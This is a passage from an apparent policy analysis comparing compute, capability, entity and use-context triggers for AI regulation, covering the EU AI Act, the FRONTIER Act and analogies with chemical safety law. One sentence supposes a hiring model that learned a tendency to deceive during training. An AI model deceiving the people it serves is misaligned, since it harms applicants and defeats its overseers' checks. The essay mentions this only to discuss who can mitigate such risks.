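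All of these methods tie the threshold to the most advanced models, so as those models grow, new models trained with an amount of compute that was once covered become exempt, however dangerous they are. If training efficiency improves quickly, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations next year could be more capable than today's largest model and still be exempt.

### The Commission's review of 10^25

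By late July 2026 the Commission had not used its power to change the threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which summarized an internal note seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months.

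Raising the threshold to 10^26 would greatly reduce the Commission's workload. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, it would have cut the number of models above the threshold from 33 to two. The Commission could still designate smaller models individually, so raising the threshold would be less risky in the EU than under the FRONTIER Act. But the Commission would have to find those models itself, without the automatic notifications that the lower threshold provides.

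Frequent changes to a threshold would make it harder for developers to plan. Epoch AI assumes in its forecast that a frontier training run currently lasts about 100 days, and developers reserve chips and hire safety staff well before a run begins. A company that planned a run of 8 × 10^24 operations to stay below the EU threshold could face unexpected duties if the Commission halved the threshold midway. A fixed threshold is more predictable, although it becomes a poorer guide to which models matter as it goes out of date.

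Regular reviews would make it easier to keep the threshold both current and predictable. Erben and colleagues propose fixed review periods, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold in between. The Commission could publish its decision on the same date each year and apply a lower threshold only to training runs that start at least six months later. It could apply a higher threshold sooner, since developers need little time to prepare for fewer duties.

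Article 51(3) doesn't specify what happens to models already above the old threshold when the Commission raises it. The delegated act could remove them all from coverage at once, as EPA's current policy allows for factories, or keep them covered until their developers show that the models no longer pose a systemic risk. The second option would cost developers more, but it would stop them from dropping safeguards on a widely used model merely because larger ones had appeared.

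## Which trigger suits which obligation

Even when a threshold is up to date, lawmakers still have to decide which duties it should trigger. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked whether a law should be based on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on "the system's actual risks", as Transformer quotes him. He also asked a group of academics for advice that month. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised lawmakers to fit each threshold to the purpose of the duty rather than look for a single best one. For example, headcount or revenue suits an exemption for start-ups, while test results suit a rule against the misuse of a dangerous capability.

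### How the four triggers compare

Bommasani and colleagues judge a threshold by how early anyone can tell whether a company has crossed it, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the measurement. It also matters which cases the trigger wrongly covers or misses, how easily a company can avoid it, and whether the person who has the duty can reduce the risk.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Entity trigger | Use-context trigger |
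|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest it can apply | Before training | Once there is a model to test | Before training | When a provider states a purpose or a deployer adopts the system |
| Who can verify it | Regulators, with help from cloud companies | Outside testers, if the developer gives them access | Accountants | Often only the deployer |
| Wrongly catches | Large, mediocre models | Models that do well in tests but not in practice | Big spenders with harmless projects | Trivial uses near a listed one |
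| Misses | Distilled and very efficient models | Skills nobody tested for | Small developers of dangerous models | Harm during training or testing, and hidden purposes |
| Easiest way round it | Use a stronger model's output | Test badly | Reclassify spending | Call the tool advisory |
| Can the person bound reduce the risk? | Yes, until the weights are public | Yes, until the weights are public | Yes, across the whole company | Partly: a deployer cannot retrain the model |

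Each trigger can support only some duties, because the triggers that apply early indicate little about danger and the informative ones apply late. For example, Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly expect a developer to have followed rules on training data if the developer learns only after deployment that the rules applied.

A duty placed on someone who cannot carry it out produces paperwork but little safety. An employer that uses AI to score job applicants can stop relying on the scores, but it cannot find and remove a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training. The developer may be able to do that, but it cannot see whether the employer's recruiters read the applications.

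### Compute as a first filter

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone. They think that compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as an easy way to find developers who might need closer scrutiny. LawAI, a legal research institute, commented on a draft of their report and called compute an excellent initial filter. It also recommended combining compute with tiers, carve-outs and exemptions, and having a capable body update the rules. Transformer replied to Newsom that a law can combine his two options, using compute to choose which models to test and the results to choose which to restrict.

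Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche are more critical in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), which they wrote for the European think tank CERRE in a project whose supporters included Amazon and Microsoft. They argue that once a law depends on one number, companies and officials focus on that number instead of the danger, and some companies will try to game it. They also suspect that a small model derived from a large one still poses the large one's risks even when its compute falls below the threshold.

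They accept that the threshold helped the EU get started, because the Commission could draw up a first list of models without long arguments about the Act's vaguer criteria. But they expect it to matter less as officials gain experience. They compare this with merger law, which still needs simple financial thresholds because officials face many mergers from across the economy. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so the Commission could assess them individually.

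That is a good reason to let expert judgement override the number, but a weaker reason to drop the filter. Officials need to hear about a model before they can assess it, and compute and spending are the only useful facts available before training. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as another simple threshold, one that is harder to game and does not depend on the technology, but it would miss a model that only its developer uses.

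### Rules for uses

Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that small models in sensitive settings can do as much harm as large general-purpose ones, or more. It recommends regulating models according to their proposed use and judging the risk partly by whether the training data suit that use. This approach tracks harm most closely, at least for decisions about people.

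The economist Samuel Hammond argues in *Ninety-five theses on AI* that regulating only by use or risk may sound friendlier to business but "often results in a far broader regulatory scope", as in the EU AI Act. He supports a compute threshold as a temporary measure, which would select a few leading laboratories for testing and disclosure.

Dean Ball answered Hammond in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* by proposing a third option, regulating conduct. Fraud is illegal whatever tool is used, so legislators could rely on existing law and amend it where AI makes new crimes possible. Hammond agreed in the comments that this would be better than the EU's approach, but said it would still be broader than a compute threshold and would not help a government choose which laboratories to watch. Ball replied that if models above a threshold needed approval in advance, the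 approving agency could become a central planner.

Ball and Hammond were partly arguing about different duties. Ball was worried about licensing, while Hammond was defending tests and disclosure, which give officials far less power. Conduct law also applies mainly after harm has occurred, which is acceptable for most fraud but not for an attack that could kill thousands.

A Texas bill gives some support to Hammond's point about breadth. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examine HB 1709, which Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to work, credit, housing or similar opportunities. They note that an algorithm determines who sees a job advertisement on social media, so a company might have had to write an impact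 assessment to post one. This reading is plausible, since the European Commission's draft guidelines classify the targeting of job advertisements as high-risk.

Still, a broad trigger does less damage if the duties are light, as they are in Colorado's new act.

### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan think both sides have chosen the wrong target, and would instead regulate the few companies that build the most powerful systems. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

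Some proponents of regulating AI developers, rather than individual models, think developers are more like banks than drug makers. A pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve each product. A bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight, so the law supervises the bank. They argue that much of the danger from AI likewise comes from what the developer does every day. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. A duty attached to one model would not address any of these. It could also miss a system of several hundred small models working together, each below the compute threshold.

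An entity trigger also avoids some awkward questions about which models count. Suppose a developer's frontier model finds a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the compute threshold. Should the new model be covered because a covered model helped to invent its design? How much does a model have to change before it counts as new and needs its own report? Under an entity trigger, the company could report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities in its systems, and between those dates whenever it makes a risky change.

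A company could try to evade Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and they expect evasion to be conspicuous in such a small industry. They have a weaker answer to dangerous models from small developers. If such models became common, they say, regulating the leading companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and "we do not have any very good answer" for the rest.

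Bommasani and colleagues also warn against the usual measures of company size, because small organisations can build very influential models, as DeepSeek did, and a huge company in another industry may only be trying AI out. A trigger based on spending on AI development largely avoids covering companies that are only experimenting. It can still miss small organisations that build influential models, and this problem grows as the cost of reproducing any given ability keeps falling.

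The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a law might do as an intermediate step. Its upper tiers require both a model above 10^26 operations and heavy spending. The bill's $1 billion threshold is a total over 36 months, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text counts spending in one year. A laboratory that spends $900 million a year would therefore meet the bill's spending test for a large developer but fall outside the sample text. The sample text would cover a company that spends $1.2 billion in its first year on models of up to 8 × 10^25 operations, but no part of the bill would.

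### Three cases

Three invented cases show where the triggers differ. In the first, a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. It never releases the model, but its staff use it as a programming agent with access to the internet. In the second, a start-up with $20 million in revenue distils a small model from another company's large one, using 2 × 10^24 operations. The small model is very good at breaking into computer systems, and the start-up publishes its weights. In the third, a firm with 40 employees sells a program, trained with 10^21 operations, that ranks job applicants.

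| Does the trigger apply? | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Entity trigger | Use-context trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large model, internal use only | Yes in the American states; disputed in the EU | Only if somebody tests it | Yes | No listed use |
| Small distilled model, good at hacking | No: below 10^26 and 10^25 | Yes, if somebody tests for hacking | No | Not until somebody attacks with it |
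| Modest model that ranks applicants | No | No dangerous ability | No | Yes |

A capability threshold and a use-context trigger would together cover all three cases in principle, but nobody has to run the capability test unless some earlier fact requires it. For the first company, that fact can be its compute or spending. The start-up is the hardest case because it is small, its model is cheap and its customers are unknown. In the EU, the Commission could designate the start-up's model individually, but it would first have to hear about the model. A rule that covered any student model whose teacher is above the threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, would apply to it earlier.

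The company in the first case would fall below the American compute threshold if it found a better method and trained the same model with 8 × 10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity trigger would still cover the company because of its spending.

Suppose the employer in the third case replaced the ranking program with a frontier chatbot. The chatbot's developer would have duties about catastrophic risk, but none of them would require anyone to tell an applicant that a machine had ranked her. A compute threshold therefore cannot replace a use trigger, even when the model is large.

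A capability threshold would also miss some dangerous models if it measured only general ability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a system trained on certain kinds of data may be dangerous in one field and still do badly on general benchmarks. They suggest several separate thresholds, any one of which would bring a system under the rules.

### Matching duties to triggers

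Based on these comparisons, the table pairs each obligation with the trigger that suits it best. The last row adds company-wide audits, where an entity trigger has the clearest advantage.

| Obligation | What should start it | What should strengthen or relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Compute threshold, before training | Very little, since the form is short |
| Security of model weights | Compute threshold or entity trigger, before training | Test results, and whether equally capable weights are already public |
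| Capability testing | Compute threshold, or a risky modification | Results of the first, cheaper tests |
| Incident reporting | The incident, whatever the model's size | Severity |
| Limits on access | Capability threshold | Safeguards, and how well potential victims can defend themselves |
| Checks on decisions about people | Use-context trigger | What the person stands to lose |
| Company-wide audit | Entity trigger | How close the company is to the frontier |

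A crude trigger, such as EPA's low reporting threshold for chlorine, is acceptable for notification because notifying costs little. A few days of paperwork would add little to the cost of a multimillion-dollar training run.

Security duties have to apply before test results are available, because a thief can copy a model as soon as training ends. An AI law could start these duties at a lower amount of compute than other duties, just as CFATS set a far lower threshold for theft than for release of the same chemical. The AI law should relax security duties for weights that the developer is about to publish, since guarding those would be pointless.

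Ball and Ramakrishnan object to capability thresholds because they could reward developers for not investigating their own models. This objection is strong if the developer decides whether to test. It is much weaker if the law requires testing above a set level of compute or spending and outsiders run some of the tests, because the developer can then no longer stay below the capability threshold by not testing.

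Williams and colleagues sketch a separate trigger for firms that modify somebody else's model. It would apply if the original model is already under the rules and the firm either has knowingly weakened its safeguards or has other reason to think the change creates unacceptable risk. One warning sign could be a modification that uses a tenth of the compute threshold. In the EU that would be 10^24 operations, about a thirteenth of what the Commission's one-third rule allows for modifying Llama 3.1 405B. The firm would have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk too far or that it had taken measures to control it. This trigger would cover a firm that knowingly removes a model's refusals using little compute, which the one-third rule normally would not.

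Incident reporting hardly needs a threshold, because a company without incidents has nothing to report. Yet the current laws limit it by compute. Meyers and colleagues note that if an AI system causes a death in the EU, the developer of the underlying model does not have to report it if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. If the system is not high-risk either, only the system's provider has to report, under general product law. Small developers could manage the scheme that Bommasani and colleagues recommend, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The list of reportable events would be narrow at first so that trivial reports do not overwhelm officials.

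Limits on access can destroy a product's value, so they need better evidence than the amount of compute used to train a model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in tests. Such limits could follow the example of the EU's rules on explosives precursors. As Williams and colleagues describe them, suppliers of substances such as ammonium nitrate must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious or unusually large purchases. An AI company could similarly vet people who want a model's full hacking abilities, but only while the model stays on the company's servers.

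The duty to check decisions about people should be triggered by how a system is used. Part of that duty should fall on the developer, who can test for bias, and part on the employer or bank, which decides how much weight to give the system's score. New York City's Local Law 144 shows that claims of exemption also need some outside check.

Company-wide audits suit an entity trigger because the auditor's questions are about the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use of AI, information security and how managers make safety decisions, as well as released products. They would start frontier developers generally at the level of best current practice, and soon move those closest to the state of the art to a stricter level that gives auditors more access to confidential information.

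### What Congress would take over and what states would keep

The FRONTIER Act would divide these duties between the federal government and the states along similar lines. Congress would take over transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. States would keep their rules on use and deployment, generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors and rules for their own purchases. Illinois could therefore keep regulating AI in hiring, but it would lose its frontier audit requirement.

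There is a reasonable case for this division. A frontier developer usually trains one model for the whole country, and different reporting deadlines in three states add cost without making the model safer. Hiring and lending take place locally, and states have long regulated both.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, from June 2026, would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but only for three years. The July bill covers a narrower set of subjects and has no end date. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to that and to the timing, because state duties would end immediately, while the private market of licensed assessors meant to oversee the largest companies would take years to build. ARI also fears that loose drafting could affect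 state laws that protect patients and consumers from unsafe AI.

The timing problem is easier to fix, for example by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins. The distilled hacking model from the second case would be harder to deal with. Its developer would have no federal duties because the model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and states could not impose transparency or audit duties of their own. They could prosecute somebody who attacked a hospital with the model, but by then the weights would be public.

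### How far the chemical sequence carries over

Chemical law applies triggers based first on quantity and then on setting, with a general duty underlying both. Each of these has a plausible counterpart in AI law, but the counterparts would need institutions that do not yet exist or only partly work.

Compute would take the place that quantity has in chemical law. Crossing the compute threshold would trigger requirements for notification, basic security and testing. For this to work, regulators would need a shared rule for counting compute that covers distillation and companies under common control, and independent evidence of how much compute developers use.

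The second step would look at what the model can do and whom it can reach. An AI developer could assume that its safeguards fail and ask what a user, or the model acting as an agent, could then do, much as an RMP operator works out the worst-case release. Instead of distance to the public, the developer would consider whether the model has an internet connection, whether outsiders can use it and whether anybody can download it. The developer would have to reassess the model before giving it new tools or publishing its weights, just as a plant must update its plan when houses go up nearby. All this requires standard tests, outside testers with access before release, and an agreed way to turn a test result into a level of duty. AI has nothing as simple for that last task as EPA's formula for blast distance.

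A general duty would apply to the start-up and to everyone else below the thresholds. It might require anyone who develops, modifies or runs an AI system to look for serious hazards that a competent person would recognise, and to take practical steps against them. American developers already owe a similar duty under ordinary negligence law, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note. SB 1047 would have spelled out a duty of reasonable care and let the attorney general sue, but only for models above its thresholds. Negligence claims usually follow an injury, whereas EPA can act on corroded pipes before they leak. An AI regulator with that power would need a right to inspect and recognised industry standards for judging a developer's practice. Such standards are still immature for AI agents, and until they improve, a small developer could not easily tell what the duty required.

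### Where the analogy fails

A developer that sends somebody a model still has the original, unlike a company that ships a tank of chlorine. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a fast office connection of one gigabit a second can copy them in under two hours. Under chemical law, regulators can count what is on a site, require the owner to remove some of it and check that it has gone. Once a model's weights are public, regulators can't count the copies or recall them. The most important duties on AI developers therefore have to apply before release, whereas a chemical plant's owner can still make it safer years after filling the tank.

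Compute is also only a proxy for danger. Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds for the cost of training with a Clean Air Act rule under which a chemical plant needs a permit if it could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. People breathe that pollutant, so cutting emissions directly reduces the harm, whereas a developer can use less compute and still train an equally dangerous model. Another of their examples, the American limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, is a closer parallel to a capability test. A laboratory can measure lead in the product itself, though no test yet measures a model's danger as reliably.

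A solvent has many uses, but they are fairly stable. EPA could list those of methylene chloride, although judging them took years. Nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose model, and agents make the problem worse. Meyers and colleagues describe an agent that moves in and out of the AI Act's high-risk uses as it works, so its legal duties could change from task to task. They think the person who gives the agent its goals and permissions often has more control over the risk than an ordinary deployer, although the Act puts most of the burden on the provider. A list of uses still works for decisions such as hiring, which a legislator can name in advance, but it works badly for an agent that can do almost anything its user can do on a computer.

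Chemical regulators have decades of accident records, which EPA used to set both thresholds and program levels. AI regulators have a few published cases, mostly from the companies involved. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian health portal. It says uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. Better reporting would help regulators learn which kinds of access and which safeguards tend to fail. It would help them much less in setting a threshold for catastrophic misuse, because they cannot wait until there have been enough catastrophes to compare.
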